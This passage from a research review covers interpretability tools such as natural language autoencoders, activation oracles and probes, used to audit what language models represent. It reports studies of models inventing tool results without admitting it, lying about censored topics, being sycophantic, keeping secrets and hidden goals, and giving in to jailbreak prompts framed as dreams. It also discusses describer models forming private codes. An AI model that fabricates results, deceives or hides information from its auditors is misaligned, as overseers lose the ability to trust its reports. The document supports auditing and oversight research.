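where h is an activation and z is the description that the AV wrote for it. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. If the average error is 0.15 and the variance is 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70. With a variance of 0.3, the same error gives an FVE of only 0.50, so FVE values from different layers or models are hard to compare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before computing FVE, so it measures only how well the NLA recovers an activation's direction.

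The AV trains by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as its reward. In an SAE, the reconstruction error passes back through the decoder to determine how each encoder weight should change, but a description consists of separate words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. For each activation, the AV writes several descriptions, the AR reconstructs the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions with lower error more likely. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely. The AR takes an ordinary training step on the same batch to reduce its error.

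This reward doesn't favour readable text. Gibberish would score just as well if the AR could decode it, and in some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while FVE rose. To keep the text readable, the researchers use both a warm start and a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the AV's word probabilities drift from those of a reference model. Writing quality still declined steadily during training.

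FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. It rose roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling of training added about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 GPU hours excluding the warm start, several times what the activation oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B needed.

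NLAs also take a lot of compute to use. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Chalnev's independent version, *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, uses the same loop from activation to description and back, also with a warm start and a KL penalty. He reported that the descriptions in his early results were often plausible, but lost a lot of information and were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

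NLAs may also help label SAE features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Lin and Chanin report that the AV for Gemma-3-27B sometimes wrote reasonable labels when given SAE feature directions, although it had trained only on whole activations. But when they gave existing labels to the AR, the resulting vectors almost never resembled the features. They stress that these trials were informal and that they do not know why the AV can label features.

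### Asking questions or reading summaries

A researcher can ask an activation oracle about a specific property, while an unprompted NLA description may never mention it. But the oracle can also guess from the question. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is therefore stronger evidence. Unprompted descriptions also suit the early stage of an investigation, when researchers don't yet know what to ask.

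An oracle's scores also depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned AVs for Claude Opus 4.6 into oracles using Pan and colleagues' data, and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. Their training data was much narrower than Karvonen and colleagues', which probably made the oracles more sensitive to wording.

The same experiment tested whether training a model to reconstruct activations makes it better at reading them in general. All the oracles that started from an AV did better than one that started from plain Opus 4.6. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and sometimes the best oracle came from an AV that had only had its warm start. Models first trained to reproduce the preceding tokens were often as good and took less compute to train, although in one test two of them reproduced text instead of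 answering the question. The reconstruction stage therefore does not yet seem worth the extra compute for building an oracle.

### Which model should do the reading

All of these methods use a copy of the target model as the reader. To test whether a larger or more capable reader works better, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. When a reader's activations differed in size from the target's, they trained a linear map from the target's activation space to the reader's. They scored each reader on how well its descriptions agreed with existing labels, and on how well its descriptions of whole activations predicted where in a text the feature directions were active.

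| Reader | Agreement with labels (0–100) | Correlation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map starts random | 64 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map trained in advance | 74 | 0.34 |

Li and colleagues call the target's advantage privileged access. For feature descriptions, similarity between the describing model's activations and the target's explains the pattern better, and the researchers also think that similarity predicts performance. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, did as well as the target, and the 70-billion-parameter model improved a great deal once the researchers trained the map to align its activations with the target's.

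The advantage is largest when labels are scarce. With 1,024 labelled features per layer (0.8% of the training set), Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final agreement score and Qwen3-8B only 35%.

Another test, with Qwen3-8B as the target, used no activations. Models saw a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and had to predict how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. A fine-tuned Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B 58%, and Qwen without fine-tuning 9%. Similar activation spaces can't directly explain the fine-tuned Qwen's advantage over Llama, because no activations were inserted. A copy of Qwen can presumably work out what Qwen would answer, while Llama has to learn Qwen's habits from examples.

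In a third test, the readers predicted what would happen if researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations with those from a different sentence. Qwen was exactly right 64% of the time and Llama 54%. These results are a good reason to start with the target's own weights, though a closely related model may describe features just as well.

### Routing answers through a list of concepts

With an activation oracle or an NLA, there is no way to tell which part of the activation led to a particular sentence. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a hybrid that makes this possible. An encoder, much like that of an SAE, reduces each activation a to a few active concepts, and a language model answers questions using only those concepts:

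a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

The encoder has 32,768 concepts and keeps the 16 strongest at each token. It doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the target model, receives a′ instead of the original activation.

Huang and colleagues' encoder, unlike an SAE's, learns by helping a decoder predict text. The researchers split web passages into three parts of 16 tokens each. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the first two parts, the encoder processes the activations from the second, and the decoder tries to predict the third. They then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what the target assumes about a user. They use only conversations in which the target's answers consistently reflect the assumption, which ties the training answers to the target's behaviour more closely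 than in LatentQA.

Without a further correction, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being active during a run of 72 million tokens. An extra loss term that nudges inactive concepts towards current activations kept more than 90% active.

After training on at least 36 million tokens, the hybrid matched a LatentQA decoder on questions about two held-out user attributes. The hybrid did badly when Huang and colleagues used a frozen SAE as its encoder, so the encoder and decoder need to train together.

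On harder tasks, the results were mixed. One task used prompts designed to trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions, and the decoder had to say from the activations what was happening. When the prompts framed the request as a dream, the hybrid identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, while LatentQA and direct questions to Llama did so in under 30%. For a more complicated trick, removing the bottleneck and giving the decoder the full activations more than tripled its success rate, so the 16 concepts had left out important information.

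The concepts are also no better than SAE features as a dictionary. Huang and colleagues added known concepts to Llama's activations and looked at the labels of the closest dictionary entries. An SAE trained on the same text gave more directly relevant labels.

This lets a researcher trace the decoder's answer back to its inputs. When Llama refuses harmful requests, it usually gives the user's safety as its reason, but in about half of 50 such cases the decoder mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts and responsibility. The label also included full stops, so this concept might be active on plenty of harmless text. Without a comparison on harmless prompts, the match shows only a possible source for the decoder's answer and doesn't establish why Llama refused.

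### Tests for auditing

A standard NLA reads one layer at one position. This is simple, but it may miss information at other layers or positions. In one audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the concept behind the hidden behaviour appeared in explanations from an NLA reading a layer just before the model's midpoint, but not in those from NLAs reading layers two-thirds of the way through. However, *Building better activation oracles* reports only marginal gains in capability from oracles that read more layers and train on text the target model wrote itself.

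In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied the question for NLAs on Qwen3-8B. Their baseline reads layer 24 of 36 and is trained for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. They first built three tests that resemble auditing tasks.

The first is about knowledge that a model has but does not report. The texts are blog posts by authors in three age groups, prose from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by writers from nine native-language groups. The NLA describes activations from several points in each text, and a judge model infers the author's age group, period or native language from the descriptions.

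To check whether direct questions would elicit the same information from Qwen, Bazzani and Mossing tried 32 wordings. With almost every wording, Qwen's answers were more accurate when it was given the NLA's descriptions than when it was given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The test therefore shows that Qwen's activations contain information missing from its answers, but an auditor with a stronger model might not need the activations.

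The second test is about why a model made a mistake. Qwen sees 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marks the correct option, and in the last it marks a wrong one. When Qwen gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the square and ask again to find out whether the square caused the error. The judge has to work out which is the case using the NLA's description of the activation at the last square.

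In the third test, Qwen gets clerical tasks that it cannot complete, for example because of a broken tool, and the researchers keep the cases where it invents a result without admitting it. The judge looks for descriptions that suggest the result is made up, such as "mock license records". The judge flagged only about 1% of transcripts without fabrication, but results varied so much between training seeds that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare NLA designs.

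They added four simpler checks, which test whether the NLA reveals a secret word, identifies a plausible method behind a maths answer that Qwen gave without written working, detects a concept injected into the activations, and makes accurate claims about the text.

### More layers, more positions and fewer false claims

Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA differs from the baseline in three ways. The AV receives activations from layers 8 through 35, although the AR still rebuilds only layer 24. The AV also receives a weighted average of the layer-24 activations at all earlier positions, with weights from a small attention layer trained alongside the AV. For the last 50 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 scores the accuracy of each description against the text and several sampled continuations, and this score becomes part of the reward.

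Reading more layers matched or beat the baseline on every test the researchers compared. The clearest gain was in noticing injected concepts. This is unsurprising because the researchers injected them at layer 12, which the baseline does not read. Adding the earlier positions helped with estimating when texts were written but made little difference elsewhere. The accuracy reward made claims about the text considerably more accurate but caused some loss of sensitivity to injected concepts.

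The timing of this reward matters. When Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training, the NLA's descriptions contained fewer false claims, mainly because they were less detailed. For example, one text described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The baseline's description placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The description from the NLA trained with accuracy rewards throughout was of an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is correct but much less specific.

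In another experiment, the AV received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text word for word, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. An AR that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this NLA. Quoting nearby text may therefore account for much of a high FVE.

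To cover long transcripts with less computation, the researchers averaged activations over windows of tokens and described each average once. The best window size depends on what the auditor is looking for. Descriptions mention the secret word mostly at the start of the reply, so wider windows dilute it. Signs of fabrication run through the whole invented passage, and detection improved as the window widened until it was longer than the passage. Training on windows of up to 256 tokens made the NLA better at identifying secret words and injected concepts from wide averages.

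### When longer training hurts

Scores on every test rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the scores diverged, even though reconstruction kept improving. Scores for secret words and injected concepts kept rising for most of the run, while those for the misleading hint and bloggers' ages stayed flat. Scores for dating texts and for naming the method behind a maths answer fell.

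Bazzani and Mossing suggest a different explanation for each pattern. Where scores stay flat, the activations may not hold the information. The hint test depends on what Qwen would have answered without the hint, and the activations may reveal little about that. None of the changes to the NLA helped with this test or with bloggers' ages, which fits this explanation. Where scores keep rising, the NLA is probably still learning to report something that helps reconstruction.

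Where scores fall, the information is probably still in the activation, but describing it does little to reduce the reconstruction error. A description has limited space, and as training goes on, details that help the AR more may replace it. The checkpoint with the highest FVE could therefore be less useful for some audits than an earlier checkpoint from the same run.

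## Checking whether a written explanation is true of the activation

A written explanation can be correct even if it contains nothing from the activation that isn't already clear from the text. False explanations can also be good enough to rebuild the activation from. Before relying on an explanation, a user needs to know whether its claims are true and whether they could have come from the text alone.

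### Text inversion and borrowed knowledge

Activation oracles spend much of their training predicting the words around an activation, so they are good at recovering nearby text. Suppose a model has just written about modular arithmetic, and the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The oracle may only have recovered the topic, and anyone with the transcript could have given the same answer. Answering from recovered text, without reporting anything more about the model's state, is called text inversion.

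The describing model can also answer from its own knowledge, for example when a user asks what the target model is hiding about a historical event. The user wants privileged information, meaning facts about the target model that neither the text nor the describing model's own knowledge would supply. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* by Millicent Li and colleagues (2026) examines whether existing methods provide it. According to Denamganaï's draft *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Li and colleagues found that the transcript alone is enough to solve existing benchmarks, and that describing models often report their own knowledge instead of the target's.

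Denamganaï also works out when an activation can add information. A transcript or activation settles a claim if the claim is true of every model run that could have produced it. If a user already has the transcript, an activation can help only with claims the transcript doesn't settle, such as what the model plans to do next. A user who has only the activation may do worse than someone reading the transcript, because the activation may not hold every detail of the text.

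A simple control is to ask the oracle the same question without giving it activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried this on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Qwen3 models know facts about these subjects but often lie about them or refuse to discuss them. The oracle detected the censorship in 5 of 9 trials with Qwen's activations and 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the transcript detected it in 5 of 9. Nine trials are too few to rank the three, but the activations showed no clear benefit. The researchers suspect that training the oracle had made it censor itself less.

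A stricter control keeps the text fixed and changes what came before it. Jakkli and colleagues wrote complete and incomplete versions of 25 problems. For example, a complete version says that a swimming pool is 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, while the incomplete version gives only its floor area, 250 square metres. They took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning about the complete problems and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete ones. They then gave the oracle the activations of these phrases in both settings and asked it whether the model was missing information.

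The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information for 59% of the phrases when the problem was complete and for 57% when it was not. Without a probe trained on the same activations, we can't tell whether the oracle failed to detect the difference or those activations did not contain it.

The researchers also studied 2,300 points where Qwen changed course in its reasoning. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason at about 10% of them. That share fell to about 5% after they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They also edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen changed course for a different reason. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and all eight answers repeated a keyword from the text just before the activations it read.

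One test did favour the oracle. Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to Qwen's activations while it answered a question about its day. The reply was almost unchanged, and a language model reading it found no difference, but the oracle's explanation mentioned the sea and described the model as mischievous. Text inversion cannot explain this, because the text contained no hint of pirates. However, an added vector may be easier to detect than a state the model reaches by itself. Oracles have had their best results on models fine-tuned to keep a secret, and those secrets may be easier to detect for the same reason, because fine-tuning can also add a strong, constant vector to the activations.

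### Training oracles on questions the text cannot answer

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to fix these faults in *Building better activation oracles*. They attribute part of the problem to the LatentQA training questions. Many are about details of a prompt that the activations may not hold, so an oracle trained on them learns to guess or stay vague.

For their replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It split the text in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that part.

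To measure the effect, the researchers built AObench, a suite of 11 tests. Some are tasks with known answers, such as naming a secret word or predicting which option the model would choose if it had to stop reasoning and answer immediately. Others measure whether answers are vague or about the wrong subject. One, like the swimming pool test, supplies activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ.

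The original training method scored 0.244 on a scale where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The combined score for avoiding false or off-topic answers rose from 69% to 85%. The researchers say that oracles still hallucinate frequently.

They also think earlier tests understated what oracles can do. On questions about why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given one activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. It matched Qwen3-8B reading the full text with about 20 activations and outperformed it with 50. Jakkli and colleagues had supplied only a handful of activations in their version of this test.

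A second objection is that the oracle can barely detect sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user. Jakkli and colleagues found an AUC of 0.60 at best. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Bauer and colleagues reply that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which hides a real difference in how strongly they favour "Yes". On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 0.83. But the earlier result was already an AUC, so this explains it only if Jakkli and colleagues calculated it from the final yes-or-no answers.

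The most important control, a model trained on the same tasks with all the preceding text but no activations, remains unfinished. Bauer and colleagues trained one early in the project, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote in *Building better activation oracles* because they are too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle could still show what a particular activation contains, but it would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the transcript.

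### Checking specific claims

Even when a description draws on the activation, some of its claims may be confabulations, which are fluent but false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions usually get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, given a text about a dynasty, the NLA might name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes rather than for individual claims.

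*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description is correct that the text is about someone's real name, but in a single sentence it gives that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

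A judge model split descriptions into separate claims and compared each with the source text. In the released NLAs for four open models, 76–93% of claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet given only a description, the judge picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. A description can evidently identify the right passage even when most of its details are wrong. The 76–93% figure may overstate the errors, since a correct claim about what the model will write next could count as unsupported by the text so far.

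Vague claims are less likely to be false, but they are also less useful. Jakkli and colleagues had a judge model examine an oracle's answers on 33 varied problems and found that 49% were generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any maths problem. Denamganaï proposes measuring how informative a claim c is by

I(c) = −log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of activations of which the claim is true. With logarithms to base 2, "the model is processing text" has an informativeness of 0 because it is true of every activation. A claim true of one activation in 1,024 has an informativeness of 10. Counting true claims without such a correction would favour an NLA that writes only platitudes.

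Repetition gives some indication of which claims to trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. *Building better activation oracles* tried asking oracles the same question ten times. The original oracle named a secret word correctly 47% of the time. Among answers that at least eight of the ten samples agreed on, 94% were correct, but only 19% of cases produced such an answer.

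Asking again doesn't expose an error that the describing model makes every time. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle which number Qwen was about to output for various arithmetic problems. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even when the true answer was 138 or −8369.

Another option is to check a claim with the NLA's own reconstructor (AR). If removing the claim makes the reconstruction worse, the claim presumably contained something true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, an essay by Šekrst and Geld, describes how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this. Removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text increased it more than removing unrelated false ones. But both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the AR a weak verifier of individual claims. They had expected the difference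 between true and false claims to reduce confabulation during training, but the rate stayed flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, confabulation increased.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each detail. The measure starts from the cosine similarity between the reconstruction ĥ and the activation h, rescaled so that 0 is the average similarity to an unrelated activation and 1 is perfect:

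r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Replacing one claim with a false alternative and reconstructing the activation again gives a second value of r. If r falls by more than a set threshold, the claim is grounded, meaning the reconstruction depends on it. For a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The score stayed high after a paraphrase but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of a description.

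The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to contain. Dingeto thinks the activations mostly lack the specific facts, because probes also recovered these much less accurately than the gist. But the model's final step picked up such details when predicting the next token, so some of them may be present in a form that the probes and the AR miss.

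### Looking for a private code

Because the verbalizer (AV) and the AR are trained together, training could give words meanings that only these two models use. For example, "Berkeley" might stand for something unrelated to Berkeley, and a human reader would have no way of knowing.

If the pair relied on unusual wording, a paraphrase should make the reconstruction much worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested paraphrases and found little evidence of a code, according to Šekrst and Geld. Denamganaï expected to find one in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and had another model rewrite 60 descriptions without changing their claims. On a scale where 0 is no damage and 1 is as bad as using the description of a different conversation, the median rewrite scored 0.02. However, 5% scored above 0.25, and nothing in their wording shows which ones.

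Shuffling the words of a description did more damage, with a score of 0.15. Denamganaï takes this to mean that any private convention concerns word order. But word order carries meaning in ordinary English, so shuffling should do some damage even without a private convention.

Private codes did appear in a simpler setting. Dingeto trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes made by filling slots in a template, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction became dependent on false statements. When a separately trained AR was given the same descriptions, the share of grounded claims in the affected slots fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. One code used a slot whose content the model had not yet read.

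A paraphrase test could miss a code of this kind, because a paraphrase that preserves every claim also preserves the false ones. An independently trained AR is therefore a better check. Denamganaï cites a similar test by Anurin, who gave descriptions written by one open model's AV to another model's AR. The descriptions remained usable, but accuracy fell by an amount equal to 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of that loss could come from differences between the two target models, so the result doesn't establish that the released NLAs use a code.

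### Why good reconstruction does not show truth

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfectly readable description with a high reconstruction score may be wrong about what the activation does. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training scores a description only by how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To rebuild an activation, a description has to identify it, but it doesn't have to explain what the activation does in the model.
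3. A clause about what the activation does can therefore be false at no cost, as long as its wording leaves the reconstruction in about the same place.
4. So a good score is no evidence that such a clause is true.

In a hypothetical example, a description of a state has two parts: apologetic words such as "sorry" activate it, and it reflects the model's choice to break bad news gently. The AR may be able to reconstruct the state from the words in the first part alone. If the second part instead described the model as estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

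One objection is that such clauses seem to affect the model's choices. In a toy experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. They rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two, and the model's choices changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the wording picks out a state that affects the choice. But that state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, and all three would respond to the steering the same way.

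The argument establishes that an explanation can reconstruct an activation well without being true. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens, since true clauses might usually give better reconstructions. Denamganaï tested this on claims about the text, which are the easiest to check. The AR rebuilt an activation from each of two competing descriptions, and the test selected the description whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation. This should favour the NLA, because the AR was trained with the AV and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

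The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. It won only 60.2% against copies of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The standard error was 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, so this result is compatible with chance. The correct description won 48–51% against copies with single words replaced without deliberately making a claim false, which suggests that the AR may respond slightly to truth.

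The geometry explains why one false claim makes so little difference. The AR's reconstruction was already about 22° away from the real activation. Changing one word moved it by about 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle is exactly 90°, the new error e satisfies

cos e = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

so e ≈ 22.06°. The false word adds about 0.06° to the error, which is also what Denamganaï measured on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78°, so the AR penalised a true description in different words far more than a false one in nearly the same words.

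This experiment used a single released NLA and treated the AV's original description as true. That assumption is doubtful, because Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released NLA for the same model lacked support in the text or contradicted it. If the original claim was false, the edit replaced one false claim with another, and we would not expect the AR to favour either. Such cases would pull the score towards 50% even if the AR could distinguish true claims from false ones. The test also leaves out claims about what the model is planning or trying to do, on which the AR could do better or worse.

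Denamganaï describes further evidence from Zhang and Turner, who changed the summaries an NLA is trained on before reinforcement learning. An NLA that started with implausible summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started with normal summaries. A judge model found only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. Very different descriptions can therefore lead to almost the same reconstruction score, although the judge rated whether claims were plausible, not whether they were true.

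### Changing the reward or the target model

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the kind of reconstruction the AR makes. It has to commit to one vector, so its best guess depends only on the average of all the activations that fit a description. If activations and guesses have length 1 and μ is that average, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose there are four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the first two still average to zero. The expected error is 2 with or without the description, so the AV gets no reward for this correct information.

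An alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and trains the AR to remove it using the description. For example, if the noisy vector lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description "horizontal" indicates that the original was (1, 0). The AV's reward depends on how much its description helps the AR remove the noise, measured at many noise levels.

This table gives the percentage of claims that the source text did not support or that it contradicted:

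| Target model | Released NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as those from standard training for identifying the text and its continuation. But most of the claims in Flow-NLA's descriptions were still unsupported, and the new reward does not check claims against the text either. Lek and colleagues caution that technical differences between the runs make it hard to credit the whole improvement to the reward.

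Dingeto changes the target model instead of the NLA. The method, called RECAP, adds linear classifiers to the model during training, and these have to recover chosen facts from its activations. The training loss becomes

L = L_language + w · L_classifiers

where w sets how much weight the classifiers get. This pushes the model to keep the chosen facts where a linear probe can find them. In the synthetic setting, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

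On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the share of true statements about the chosen words rose from 6% to 44%. A probe also distinguished the NLA's true claims from its false ones more reliably, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.82 without RECAP. Dingeto then inserted false words into descriptions, choosing them to keep the reconstruction score high. The probe still detected them with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model fell to chance.

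These benefits apply only to facts that the researcher chose before training. For other words, RECAP gave the probe no advantage. A researcher who knows which facts matter could use the probe instead, so the method helps little with the open-ended questions that make written descriptions attractive. The method also requires access to the target model's training.

### Confirming a description by other means

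Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them with other methods. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. These examples are good evidence for the general explanation, even if the individual descriptions contained errors.

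Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation is hardest to get in the cases where people most want to use NLAs. No record exists against which to check an explanation that describes a hidden goal or a model's belief that it is being tested. Mentions of evaluation vary with how realistic a test is, but this shows only that some state tracks the difference. A state that represents how artificial a prompt sounds would produce the same variation.

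An auditor should test claims about what an activation does by intervention. The auditor could edit the clause that makes the claim, reconstruct an activation from each version of the explanation, and steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. If the edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the clause. If the reconstruction changes, the auditor can check whether steering affects the model's behavior as expected if the clause were true. The auditor should also report claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, and mark any untested claim about its role as a hypothesis.

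Šekrst and Geld suggest taking the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for claims that nobody can test. This is a reasonable warning, but no experiment shows that NLAs make at least as many mistakes about a model's processing as about its input. Denamganaï proposes creating the internal state deliberately, for example by steering a model towards a persona while leaving the transcript unchanged. The researcher would then know the right answer, and someone reading only the transcript could do no better than chance.

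### Information that descriptions leave out

Descriptions can also omit what an activation contains. In Dingeto's marketplace scenes, linear probes recovered some facts 55–72% of the time, but the AV stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. A probe was also more accurate than the AV on Pythia after RECAP training. When both found the same share of the chosen words, about 80% of the probe's answers were correct, compared with 44–63% of the AV's. A larger AR and a direct reward for true statements did not close the gap.

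The missing facts in these experiments were ordinary words, so the AV could have expressed them. Other information may be harder to put into words. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the score doesn't show whether this part is noise, detail that didn't fit in the explanation, or something with no convenient name. Denamganaï suggests using probes of increasing complexity to look for information that the model's later layers could use but that never appears in the AV's explanations.

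Some information may bypass the activation, because attention lets later tokens draw on many earlier positions. So if the description of one activation doesn't mention a hidden goal, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

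## Detecting a property that can be named in advance

Dingeto's probes recovered facts that an NLA failed to state, but the researcher had to know which facts to look for. In many practical cases, people already know which property they want to detect. A company may want to know whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, or an auditor may want to know whether a model is lying. Anyone who can collect examples with and without the property can train a probe on some of them and use the rest to measure how often the probe is wrong.

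### Training a probe

The researcher labels each text 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't, runs the model on the texts and records activations at one layer. A linear probe gives each activation h the score

s(h) = w · h + b

where w holds the probe's weights and b is a constant. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and chooses w and b to minimise

average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

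where y is the label. The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights and 500 training examples could fit almost any set of labels, including random ones.

A simpler method, difference of means, has no penalty to tune:

w = (mean activation of positive examples) − (mean activation of negative examples)

Logistic regression can adjust its weights to reduce the effect of an interfering feature, as the probe with weights (1, −0.75) did in the two-dimensional example. Difference of means can't do this, but it is less prone to overfitting.

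The probe scores each token separately, so the researcher needs a rule for turning these scores into one score for the text. Suppose the scores for four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 0. The last token gives 0, the mean is 1.5 and the maximum is 6. Attention pooling learns which tokens should count:

score = Σ a_t (h_t · v), where a_t = e^(h_t · q) / Σ e^(h_j · q)

The vector v plays the role of w, and a second learned vector, q, determines each token's weight in the total. If the third token gets 90% of the weight, the score is 5.4.

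Researchers choose the layer, the penalty and the pooling rule using validation data separate from the training and test data. The choice of layer matters a lot. Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared single layers with all layers combined, for both SAE features and mean-based directions, in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*. A single layer did better on validation data in 93% of cases. On test data, the best single layer beat the combination in 84% of comparisons.

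To get a yes-or-no answer, the researcher also has to set a threshold. Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, only about 9% of the flagged prompts will be harmful. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, and a probe with an excellent AUC may still produce mostly false alarms.

The final test should use examples that played no part in any of these choices, preferably from a different source. Bersia and Gaintseva tested their hidden-word probes on examples from the same source.

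### Control tasks and shortcuts

A probe may get a high score because it has memorised labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech. It could learn that "walk" is a verb without the activations containing anything about grammar, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out. To build a control task, the researcher gives every distinct word a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb. The researcher then relabels the whole dataset and trains the same kind of probe on it. The result is a measure called selectivity:

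selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

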